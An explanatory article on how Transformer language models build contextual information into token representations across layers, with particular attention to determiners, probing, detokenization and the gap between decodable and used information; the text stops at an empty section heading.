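# Contextual Information in the Middle Layers of Transformers, and Whether the Model Uses It

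## Tokens, layers and context in a Transformer

A Transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then revises those vectors through a stack of layers, and at each layer a vector can take in more information about the surrounding text. By the middle of the stack, even the vector for a word with little meaning of its own, such as "the", contains a lot of information about the sentence around it. Researchers can often extract some of this information, but it is harder to determine whether the model uses it.

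A representation, or hidden state, is the vector that a Transformer has for one token position after a given layer. The middle layers are those between the first few and the last few. A token's context is all the other tokens in the text that its position can get information from.

If each word is one token, the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet are on the table" has ten tokens, and the last "the" is at position 9. It is a determiner, a word that introduces a noun phrase. Determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks are function tokens, which are frequent and have a mainly grammatical role.

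### The starting vector

Before the first layer, the vector at position 9 contains no information about keys or cabinets. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, describe this initial vector as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position. The initial vectors for "the" at positions 4 and 9 therefore differ only in the position part. Many newer models introduce position during the attention step instead, so the two vectors start out identical. In both designs, the layers must have added any information about the rest of the sentence that later appears at position 9.

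### What one layer does

Each layer makes two additions to the vector. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the update for position $i$ at layer $l$ of a left-to-right model is

$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1}\, W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}$$

$$x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + g\!\left(m_i^{l} W_{\text{in}}^{l}\right) W_{\text{out}}^{l}$$

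Here $x_i^{l-1}$ is the representation from the layer below, and $x_i^{l}$ is the one that goes to the layer above. The formula leaves out normalization, a rescaling of the vector that modern models apply before each of the two steps.

The first line is attention. It runs in $H$ parallel units called heads. For each position $j$ within reach, a head takes the vector $x_j^{l-1}$, passes it through two learned matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what the head copies and how it writes the copy into the receiving vector, and multiplies the result by a weight $a_{i,j}$. The weights come from a comparison between positions:

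$$a_{i}^{l,h} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i^{l-1}W_Q^{l,h}\,\left(X_{\le i}^{l-1}W_K^{l,h}\right)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The matrix $W_Q$ turns the receiving vector into a "query", $W_K$ turns every vector within reach (stacked as the rows of $X$) into a "key", and a good match between the two gives a high score. Dividing by the square root of $d_h$, the size of the head's vectors, keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax function then turns them into positive weights that add up to one, so the head's output is a weighted average. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example with three tokens in which the last position puts 30.9% of its weight on the first token, 44.0% on the second and 25.1% on itself, so about three quarters of what this head adds to that position comes from other tokens.

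The second line is the feed-forward step. It multiplies the vector by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. It has no index $j$ because it works on one position at a time. *Sightline* (2026) points out that normalization also acts on each position alone, so attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. The exception is hybrid models that replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions.

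In the formula, layer $l$ reads only $x_j^{l-1}$, the output of the layer below, from the other positions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if the model computes something useful about "keys" only at layer 10, a head at layer 3 cannot use it and may have to compute it again. Information can also pass through intermediate positions. The fact that the subject is plural may move from "keys" to "are" at one layer and from "are" to the last "the" at a later one, or it may go directly from "keys" to "the". Finding it at position 9 therefore does not show which route it took.

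Both lines begin with the old vector and add to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

### Left-to-right and masked models

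The condition $j \le i$ in the formula makes this a left-to-right model, the kind that generates text. The vector at each position depends only on the text up to and including that position (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026), and the model is trained to predict the next token. At the last "the" in "The keys to the old cabinet are on the", the model can use all nine tokens so far and has to predict "table". If a researcher finds something about tables in the vector at position 9, it must be a prediction, because "table" comes later in the text.

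A masked model such as BERT does not have this condition, so $j$ runs over the whole text. The last "the" can use information from all ten tokens, including "table". In such a model, the same finding might just reflect a copy of the neighbouring word.

The training task differs as well. In the version that Voita and colleagues study, the model must restore a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens. A blank marker replaces a chosen token 80% of the time, a random token replaces it 10% of the time, and otherwise the token stays as it was. If position 9 is chosen, the model must predict "the", the word at that position, and usually has to get it from the surrounding words. The model has nothing to predict at most positions in a given pass, but it cannot identify those positions with certainty, since a token that looks ordinary may be a random substitute.

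### Two jobs for one vector

In either kind of model, a token's representation has two roles. Voita and colleagues describe these as predicting the output at the token's own position and preserving what the model needs to build the representations of other tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, make much the same distinction for left-to-right models, between a representation's role in processing the current token and its role as input to the attention of later tokens.

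In the example sentence, a left-to-right model has to predict "are" at "cabinet", and the plural it needs comes from "keys", four tokens back. At the "the" before "old cabinet", the model has to predict "old", and the plural hardly helps because "old" could just as well follow "The key to the". If the vector at that "the" carries the plural anyway, that information can help only with predictions at later tokens, if it helps at all.

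*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tests two explanations for why training produces information at one position that is useful at later ones. Under "pre-caching", the model learns to compute things at a position because they will help at later positions. Under "breadcrumbs", each position computes only what helps its own prediction, and the result happens to be useful later too. To distinguish the two, Wu, Morris and Levine train models "myopically", which means that training does not use the errors at later positions to correct the vectors at earlier positions. Later positions can still use those vectors, but the model isn't trained to make them useful there.

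In the small GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters), normal training reaches a prediction loss of 3.28 (lower is better) and myopic training 3.40, a slight difference. When the experimenters zero out everything that attention would take from other positions, the loss is 5.33. So the vectors at earlier positions help later predictions a great deal, and in this model nearly all of that help comes without any training for it. The gap between normal and myopic training grows with model size, and Wu and colleagues no longer consider it negligible for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

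*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much wider gap for tiny models trained on children's stories, 2.53 with normal training against 3.29 with myopic training. This gap is not really comparable with Wu's. The data differ, and Rofin and colleagues block the correction later in the computation, after the keys and values, so the matrices that fetch information from other positions also lose most of their training signal. In Wu's version those matrices are still trained, which could by itself account for a good part of the difference. Even so, probes (separate classifiers trained to read a property off the representations) recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both sorts of model, which suggests that simple syntax does not need pre-caching.

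Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation, which may be the most important one for a word like "the". A Transformer applies the same matrices at every position. If the model learns to track whether the subject is singular or plural because that helps at "cabinet", the same computation also runs at "the", where it helps much less. They call this circuit sharing. As a result, a property can appear in a vector even if it is useful there for neither the present prediction nor any later one. They see this effect in a model trained on the board game Othello. Probes can recover the state of squares that don't affect the next legal move, though less reliably than the state of squares that do.

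The lower and middle layers also seem to do most of the second job. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked three 32-layer models for the capitals of countries while replacing the representations of all earlier tokens with random vectors at some layer. Doing this in roughly the top 30% of layers did not reduce accuracy, but doing it in the low layers brought accuracy close to chance. The pattern from this one easy task is not universal. On questions about a paragraph of text, two of the three models, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, did not reach their full accuracy at any layer where the random vectors were inserted.

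### Present, decodable, used

The claim that the last "the" in the example "contains" the fact that the subject is plural could mean any of three things, some stronger than others.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that the vector would have been different if the subject had been singular. For left-to-right models this is almost always true. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the architecture and its training, two different texts give different final vectors at their last token with probability one. The paper also compares about five billion pairs of texts across several models and layers, and finds no exceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through the layers and 0.620 apart after the last,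 against a threshold of 0.000001 for counting two vectors as the same. Since position 9 is the last token of the text so far, its vector in principle determines everything before it.

Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed whole texts from the representations at all positions of a layer, getting every token right for 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small. Recovering the text from a single vector is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for this to future work. Even when two texts produce different vectors, the difference can be too small or too tangled for anyone to find, or for the model to act on.

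Information is decodable when a stated kind of probe can recover it. For example, if a simple classifier trained on the vectors of "the" from thousands of sentences can tell singular subjects from plural ones in new sentences, then the subject's number is decodable at "the" by that kind of classifier. Saying that information is decodable is a stronger claim than saying it is present, and it is always relative to the probe. When a probe fails, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows that either the information is missing or the probe is not expressive enough. For information that the preceding words determine, the result of Nikolaou and colleagues points to the second explanation.

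The strongest claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that changing it inside the model changes the output to match. For example, a researcher could edit the vector at "the" so that it encodes a singular subject, leave everything else alone, and check whether a later verb or pronoun becomes singular too. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, connect this with the interventionist account of causation in philosophy of science, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. A probe is a second system that researchers train after the first, and it does not intervene on the original model. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's success therefore doesn't show whether the original model uses the property in its predictions.

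Millière and Buckner give an example of information that can be decoded but isn't used. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, an observer with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with that information.

Wu and colleagues built a synthetic task in which each position receives a random number $x$, and the quantity $\sin(10x)$ is useless for the answer at that position but often needed at the ten positions after it. A normally trained two-layer model still computes $\sin(10x)$ in its first layer, and later positions apparently pick it up from there. Myopic models, whose training gives no incentive to compute it for later positions, do far worse. After the second layer, a probe can still find $\sin(10x)$ at the original position, but it is no longer useful because no attention step remains through which another position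 could read it, and the answer at the original position does not depend on it.

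## How a token's representation changes from layer to layer

The two-layer model in that task revises each vector only twice, while larger models do so dozens of times. A property that is easy to find after one layer can be hard to find a few layers later. The usual account of how this happens comes from Voita and colleagues, who compared three small Transformers in 2019. Later work on much larger models broadly supports this account, although one of its main results does not reappear in BERT.

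### Three tasks for the same architecture

The three models had the same architecture (six layers of eight heads, with vectors of 512 numbers) and the same initial parameters, and were trained on the same English sentences. They differed only in their task: one predicted the next token, one restored masked tokens, and one translated English into German. In the translation model, Voita and colleagues studied only the encoder, the stack of layers that processes the English sentence. The encoder passes its vectors to a second stack, the decoder, which produces the German, so the encoder itself predicts nothing.

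The experiment builds on the information bottleneck, the idea that a network that learns to predict an output Y from an input X should keep the parts of X that help predict Y and discard the rest. Since the three tasks have different outputs, their vectors should keep different information. At the last "the" in the example sentence, the difference between "the" and "a" may not matter much for a left-to-right model, but a translation model needs to keep the word's identity because it has to translate it.

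### Estimating what a vector retains

To test this, Voita and colleagues estimated the mutual information between a token and its vector, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the token. This is hard to calculate directly because the vectors are continuous and almost no two are identical, so they grouped nearby vectors together. They gathered 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent subwords (the words and pieces of words that make up the vocabulary) and recorded the vector of each occurrence at each layer. A clustering algorithm then divided each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, with an average of 500 vectors in each.

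From then on, each vector counts only as a cluster number. The mutual information follows from how often each token $t$ falls into each cluster $c$:

$$I(T;C)=\sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose "the" and "of" were the only tokens and were equally common. If every cluster contained only one of them, the cluster number would identify the token, and the mutual information would be 1 bit. If one token made up 90% of each cluster, the mutual information would be about 0.53 bits. If every cluster were half "the" and half "of", it would be zero.

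Because the clusters are coarse, the estimate can fall even when the token can still be determined from its vector. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that this is almost always possible in a left-to-right model. When the estimate falls, occurrences of "the" no longer lie close together and apart from occurrences of other words, and other properties have more influence on where each vector lies.

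### What each task does to the current token

In the left-to-right model, information about the current token decreases from layer to layer. In the translation encoder it decreases much less. In the masked model it decreases at first and then recovers in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the first phase context encoding, because the vector gains information about the surrounding text and partly loses the identity of its own token, and they call the second phase token reconstruction.

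They also estimated the information about the token the model has to predict. For the masked model, they used only positions where a random token had replaced the original, since the input and the correct answer are otherwise often the same. In both models, information about the input token falls while information about the answer rises. These changes separate more clearly into stages in the masked model.

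A different comparison supports the view that the task is responsible. Voita and colleagues compared models using canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely two sets of vectors match after the best linear transformation of each. Models trained on different tasks differed far more than models trained on the same task from different random starting parameters. The translation encoder and the masked model were closer to each other than either was to the left-to-right model. Both see the whole sentence, and both have to preserve or restore the word at each position.

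### How information can come back

The recovery in the masked model seems to violate the data processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on data can add information about the data's source. Each layer of a Transformer computes its output from the layer below, so information about the input should never increase from one layer to the next.

The theorem applies to the vectors at all positions in a layer taken together. It doesn't apply to a single position, because attention brings in information from the others. Suppose training has replaced the last "the" in the example with a random token, so the masked model receives "The keys to the old cabinet are on seven table". The starting vector at position 9 contains no information about the missing "the". But "on" and "table" make a determiner very likely there, and attention can move information from their positions to position 9. The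 vector at position 9 then contains more information about "the", although the layer as a whole contains no more than before.

The recovery also appears when the input token is correct, although the masked model cannot determine for certain that it is. Voita and colleagues conclude that the extra information comes from the other tokens. At positions with random substitutes, that is the only possible source. At positions where the input token is correct, the residual stream may instead have kept the token's identity in a form that the clusters missed, and the top layers may simply make it prominent again. The estimate can't distinguish between these two explanations.

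### The nearest-neighbour test

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is difficult to estimate from a sample of high-dimensional vectors, so they also ran a simpler test. They picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. For every occurrence, they found the closest vectors at the same layer and checked whether these neighbours shared a given property with it. If they usually do, the property strongly influences where the vectors lie.

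The test for token identity added 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar starting vectors. For "is", these include "are", "was" and "were". If a vector kept no information about its token's identity, only about one in ten of its neighbours would be the same word. The results closely match the mutual-information curves, including the recovery in the masked model.

In the same test, the identity of the previous token matters less in each higher layer of the left-to-right model, while the identity of the next token, which the model cannot see, matters more. In the masked model, the influence of neighbouring words grows up to the second layer and then declines. Information about the token's position in the sentence fades in both models but lasts much longer in the translation encoder.

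For syntax, Voita and colleagues used the tags of combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which specify what a word combines with on each side. For example, a transitive verb has the tag (S\NP)/NP because it takes a noun phrase on its right and another on its left to form a sentence. The two sides can therefore be tested separately. The left-to-right model first builds up information about the left part of the tag, then loses it as information about the right part forms. In the masked model, the influence of the whole tag declines in the higher layers. The test can't show much about "the", which nearly always has the same tag, NP/N, meaning that it takes a noun on its right to form a noun phrase.

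These results come from six-layer models, and the mutual-information estimates cover only very frequent tokens. The frequency restriction matters little for conclusions about function tokens, which are among the most frequent. It matters more for conclusions about words in general, because frequent tokens change more between layers than rare ones in the left-to-right and translation models. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes a newer estimate that is not limited to frequent tokens. It discretizes the vectors of all tokens and compares their overall distribution with the distribution for one particular token, then for that token after a particular preceding token, and so on up to sequences of four. This measures how much a single vector reflects the recent context as well as its own token.

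### Word identity and inflection in newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (also circulated as *Echoes of BERT*), tested 25 models, from BERT Base (110 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B (7.6 billion). At each layer, they trained probes to recover a word's lexeme, or dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, such as the past tense that "walked" and "jumped" share. Their main probe was linear, so it could only add up the numbers in the vector with fixed weights.

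The accuracy of the linear probe for English lexemes, at five depths, shows the general decline and how much it varies between models:

| Model (layers) | Start | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (12) | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| GPT-2 Small (12) | 0.840 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.530 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 0.980 | 0.928 | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.772 |
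| Gemma 2 2B (26) | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.694 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | 0.864 | 0.794 | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.781 |

In every English model, lexeme accuracy is lower at the end than at the start, while the linear probe's accuracy on inflection stays between about 0.90 and 0.98 at all five depths. So the vectors lose information about their own word's lexeme faster than information about its inflection. This may be because inflection restricts which words can follow, which makes it useful for predicting the next token. Li and Subramani point out another explanation for part of the gap. There are far more lexemes than inflections, which makes the lexeme task harder, and many of the errors involve rare words.

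For left-to-right models, this broadly agrees with the account from 2019. But in the newer Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, lexeme accuracy doesn't decline steadily. It drops by the halfway point and is higher again three quarters of the way through. Li and Subramani also found that in some models a few numbers in the vector become very large in the middle layers (up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 at most in Llama-3-8B), so that nearly all the variation lies along a handful of directions. This doesn't explain the dip, because variation is concentrated in the same way in GPT-2 and Pythia, where accuracy declines steadily, and the dip occurs without that concentration in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2.

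Word-identity accuracy falls at every step in both BERT Base and BERT Large, although Voita's account predicts that a masked model like BERT should recover word identity near the top. Word splitting may be part of the reason. Li and Subramani represent a word of several subwords by the vector of the last one, and BERT splits words into more pieces than GPT-2 does. If the top layers restore that last piece, such as an ending, that does not restore the whole word. The six-layer models also differ from BERT in size and training data, and the two tests measure different things, so recovery near the top may not be a general property of masked models.

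How much identity a model appears to lose also depends on the probe. Li and Subramani trained a second probe, a small neural network that can combine the numbers in more complex ways. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, it recovers the lexeme with 0.901 accuracy, compared with 0.610 for the linear probe. Much of the information that seems lost in this model is therefore still present, but in a form the linear probe can't read. At the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the neural probe's accuracy is only 0.075, while the linear probe's is 0.530. The neural probe probably wasn't trained successfully there, since the linear probe shows that the information is present.

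To check for memorization, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same probes to predict it. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random labels, is mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection. For English lexemes it stays below 0.19 with the linear probe, and they conclude that the high lexeme accuracy in early layers comes mainly from surface correlations. That conclusion is reasonable, but low selectivity does not mean that word identity is missing. A probe that recognizes the exact form "walked" can learn to map it to "walk" or to an arbitrary label about equally well, so information about the form raises both scores. Low selectivity suggests that the probe relies mainly on the form itself rather than on a more abstract "walk" that several forms share.

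The changes also develop during training. In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, lexeme accuracy is highest at early checkpoints and tends to fall as training continues, while inflection remains easy to decode from early on. This supports the bottleneck idea, because a model with little training has had little pressure to discard information.

None of these results directly concerns determiners, because the English data consist of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and "the" has no inflection. The study also measures only correlations. Even when Li and Subramani edit the vectors, they check the effect on the probe, not on the model's output.

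### Assembling words from subwords

Some probe scores rise sharply in the early layers. In Russian, the linear probe for lexemes scores 0.315 on the starting vectors of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.960 a quarter of the way through the model, probably because the tokenizer splits many Russian words. The last subword may be just an ending, whose starting vector contains nothing about the rest of the word. The later vector can represent the whole word because attention has added information from the earlier subwords. As in the masked model, the information gained at one position comes from other positions in the layer.

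Researchers call this process detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues. Detokenization is probably the best-understood case of a vector changing from representing a single token to representing something larger.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that are normally a single token into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then compared the vector at the last piece with the model's table of input vectors. From layer 8 onwards in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the closest entry was usually the original word. The match rate peaked at over 80% at layer 15 and then declined, possibly because the vector was beginning to represent the next token.

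Words that the tokenizer normally splits into several tokens have no entry in that table. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the complete word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For about 23% of the words, this did not work with a vector from any layer.

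They also tested whether the feed-forward steps are needed. For each word, they removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers. The share of artificially split words that they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of outputs at random made almost no difference. In a second test, the model named the capitals of countries whose names were split in two. Accuracy fell from 88% to 74% with random removals and to 41% with targeted ones. So the assembled word matters for the model's answer, which a probe alone could not have shown.

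Busigin and Pinter (2026) worked out the steps in more detail in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They measure success by how similar the vector at a split word's last piece, near the top of the model, is to the vector for the same word as a single token. In Llama2-7B, the fifth of split words with the highest similarity led to the same most likely next token as the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. Success depends heavily on where the word is split. "Ad" plus "vanced" works, but after "advance" plus "d" the model's predictions include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word.

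Their main method is activation patching, which replaces a vector inside the model with one computed on another input. They chose pairs of split words that share their last piece. The model assembles "po" and "or" into "poor", but fails to assemble "err" and "or" into "error". Since the last piece is the same, any difference in its vector must come from the first piece through attention. In the second layer (Layer 1 in their numbering, which starts at zero), they replaced the attention output at the last piece of the failed word with the output from the successful one. This closed 53% of the gap between failure and success and produced a vector for "poor", although the model had received "error".

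For word pairs that share a first piece, such as "fo" plus "lder" and "fo" plus "od", patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last piece. Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as looking up a stored word, but Busigin and Pinter found that gradually strengthening its output improves the result with no sudden jump. They argue that this rules out a discrete lookup.

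The model also uses attention in this layer for ordinary sequences, but it matters less for them than for split words. Busigin and Pinter ran a similar test on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Patching attention closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure.

Longer words need more layers, and the pieces in the middle help pass information along. Busigin and Pinter showed this with pairs of words that differ only in their first piece. They replaced the vectors at the middle pieces of the successful word with those from the failed word. The middle tokens were the same in both, so the replacement could only change what their vectors had picked up from other positions. Replacing all the middle vectors at once reduced the similarity at the last piece by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. Each middle position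 affects the result within a window of two or three layers, which moves up by about one layer per position.

This example shows a vector's second role, because a middle piece holds information about an earlier token that a later position uses. The last piece can also attend to the first one directly, so no single middle piece is essential as a relay. Disrupting several relays together did 1.4 to 1.6 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the remaining relays partly compensate when only one is disrupted.

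Busigin and Pinter ran these experiments only on words that the tokenizer can represent as one token. They leave open whether the same mechanism assembles names and technical terms that always consist of several tokens.

### How the depth of the stages varies

The two studies place the completion of a word at different layers because they measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues recover most artificially split words only in the middle layers of Llama2-7B, while Busigin and Pinter find that by Layer 2 the last position already has enough information for later layers to complete a two-piece word. The vector can contain this information before it resembles the word's entry in the input table. The layer where a stage starts can therefore vary considerably with the test used.

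The number of layers this takes also depends on how the model represents position. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families. Models with rotary encoding, which introduces relative position during attention, reached 80% of the full effect within one to five layers. Models that add a learned vector for each position to the starting vector, as GPT-2 does, took five to ten. Neither model size nor the total number of layers explained the difference. The reason may be that a head that can use relative position directly finds the previous token at once, while the other models first have to compute which position is the previous one. Busigin and Pinter say that this explanation fits all twelve models but that they have not tested it.

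After the model combines tokens into words, the vectors continue to take in context. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) measures how well the similarities between vectors at one position predict the similarities at another. In deeper layers of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b, the similarities at the last token and at earlier tokens predict each other better, especially in DeepSeek-V3. One would expect this if each position took in more of a shared context. The result does not show which properties of the context the positions share, or whether later computation needs those properties at both positions.

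In some modern models, a token's representation shifts from matching the current token to matching the next one only in the late layers. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) found this in Gemma-2-2B by converting the vector at each layer into its five best-matching tokens and checking whether these included the input token or the one after it. This fits the probing results of Li and Subramani, who could still recover 79% of lexemes three quarters of the way through the same model.

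This method detects a prediction only once it is in the format of the model's vocabulary, so the prediction may begin to form earlier. In the middle layers of a left-to-right model, a vector can contain its own token, information from earlier tokens and the beginnings of a prediction at the same time, each detectable by a different test.

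## What determiners and other frequent tokens encode about their context

Several studies suggest that the vectors of determiners and other frequent tokens change more with context than those of nouns. The best-known measurement, from 2025, is open to other explanations and does not show at which layers the effect occurs.

### Change and influence

Voita and colleagues compared frequent and rare tokens on two measures, both based on canonical correlation analysis, which they also applied to models trained on different tasks. The analysis gives the similarity between two sets of vectors as a number from 0 to 1, and the distance between them is 1 minus that number.

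The "change" of a group of tokens, such as all prepositions, is the distance between their vectors at one layer and at the next. To measure the "influence" of a token at a layer, Voita and colleagues process the sentence twice, once as usual and once while preventing all other tokens from attending to that token at that layer. The influence is the distance between the other tokens' vectors in the two runs.

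In the left-to-right model and the translation encoder, frequent tokens change more than rare ones at every layer. In the left-to-right model, the difference shrinks towards the top, perhaps because the top layers mainly work on the next token. In the masked model, by contrast, rare tokens change more than frequent ones near the top, where the model restores the identity of its tokens.

Rare tokens generally influence other tokens more than frequent ones do. Parts of speech follow the same pattern, with prepositions and conjunctions changing more and influencing other tokens less. On these measures, a word like "the" receives more information than it passes on.

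Some of the difference in influence comes from overfitting. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the left-to-right model. This extreme influence disappeared when Voita and colleagues retrained both models, replacing each input token with a random one 10% of the time. The masked model's training already includes such replacements, and its lower layers did not show this effect.

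The groups may also change by different amounts partly because of how many different words they contain. A group of rare tokens contains many, so its vectors differ largely by word, and those differences may persist from one layer to the next. A group of very frequent tokens contains only a few, so more of the variation among its vectors comes from context, which attention keeps revising.

### Rebuilding the preceding text from one token

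Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested directly how much of the preceding text they could rebuild from a single token's vectors. They collect the vectors $h_i^1,\dots,h_i^L$ of token $i$ from all $L$ layers. A trained linear step $f$ merges them, and a small two-layer network $g$ turns the result into a single vector $e_i$. A decoder, which starts as a copy of the original model and receives further training, then takes $e_i$ as input and tries to generate the prefix, meaning all the tokens before token $i$. The score is the decoder's loss:

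$$e_i = g\!\left(f\!\left([h_i^1, h_i^2, \dots, h_i^L]\right)\right)$$

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\mid e_i)$$

For the last "the" in "The keys to the old cabinet are on the", the score measures how much probability the decoder gives to "The keys to the old cabinet are on" when its only input comes from the vectors at position 9. A lower score means the decoder can recover more of the text, and Razzhigaev and colleagues call a token with a lower score more contextualized.

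Razzhigaev and colleagues trained the decoder mainly on simple stories and textbook-like texts and scored the tokens in random fragments of Wikipedia articles. In OPT, Phi and Llama models of different sizes, the decoder's average loss was lowest for determiners and punctuation and among the highest for nouns. Prepositions were also easy to decode from, and adjectives were hard. The researchers suggest that models may use apparently minor tokens, such as determiners and punctuation, to collect memory or overall meaning. They also deleted such tokens from prompts, which tests whether the models use them rather than what can be decoded from them.

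The method pools all layers, so it does not show that the context is in the middle ones. A "the" could score equally low whether the prefix can be recovered from its vector halfway through the model or only near the top.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also compare the score with how linearly each token's vector changes between layers. For each pair of adjacent layers, they fit one matrix $A$ that maps the vectors of all tokens at the lower layer as closely as possible onto those at the higher layer. The error for token $i$ is

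$$E_i^l = \lVert A h_i^l - h_i^{l+1}\rVert_2$$

Tokens with a low error, averaged over the layers, also tend to have a low score $C$. This correlation is strong in only some of the 13 models, although the paper describes it as strong. The correlation ranges from 0.050 in Llama-3 8B to 0.561 in Gemma-2-9B, with a median of 0.367. Linearity accounts for about 13% of the variance in the score at the median, and about 0.25% in Llama-3 8B.

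Frequency could explain part of this correlation too, since the matrix minimizes the total error over all occurrences and so fits common tokens best. It could also explain how "the" can change a lot by Voita's measure but almost linearly by this one. One matrix can move all the vectors of "the" to roughly the right region while getting many of the differences between them wrong, and Voita's measure depends on those differences.

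### Other explanations for the low scores

A low score can mean that the vector contains a lot of context, but it can also mean that the prefix was easy to guess. For an ideal decoder, the average score for tokens of type $t$ would be

$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid t] = H(\text{prefix}\mid t) - I(\text{prefix};e\mid t)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the prefix given only the token's identity, for example that it is "the". The second is how much the rest of the vector reduces that uncertainty. A claim about context depends on the second term, but $C$ combines both, and Razzhigaev and colleagues report no control that separates them.

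The first term grows with prefix length because, as the formula is written, every additional token adds to the loss. Averaging the loss per token would remove this direct effect, but a single vector would still have to account for more text at later positions. Length probably doesn't explain the ranking, though. "The" usually comes only a word or two before its noun, so their prefixes are almost equally long. A full stop has a longer prefix than any other token in its sentence, yet punctuation still scores low. But a "The" that opens a fragment has no prefix to rebuild, and many such cases would lower the average for determiners.

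Grammar can also help the decoder predict the word before the token. That word is often a preposition or a verb if the token is "the", and a determiner or an adjective if the token is a noun. A noun may even be the better clue, because "the" alone accounts for a large share of the words before nouns. Both clues mainly help predict the end of the prefix, so they should matter little in long fragments.

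A more serious problem is that "the" appears constantly in the decoder's training data, while many of the nouns in Wikipedia articles may appear rarely or never. The decoder could therefore be much better at extracting context from the vectors of "the" than from those of an unusual noun, even if both contained the same amount. This would produce the ranking that Razzhigaev and colleagues found. They acknowledge that the decoder's architecture, training data and optimization may affect the scores.

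A token's frequency also affects its vectors. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors at each layer of the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, then measured how unlikely new vectors were under that distribution. In the lower layers, frequent tokens were close to the centre and rare ones near the edge. This pattern was weaker in the higher layers. LLM-Microscope's pooling includes the lower layers, so some of the difference between determiners and nouns may come from word frequency.

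A second decoder given only the token and its position could provide a baseline. Suppose its loss was 60 for "the" and 80 for "cabinet", and that the model's vectors reduced these to 50 and 60. "The" would still have the lower loss, but its vectors would have contributed half as much information about the prefix as those of "cabinet". This baseline would account for length and grammar. Comparing function tokens with equally frequent nouns would help control for the decoder's uneven training.

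### Results from individual layers

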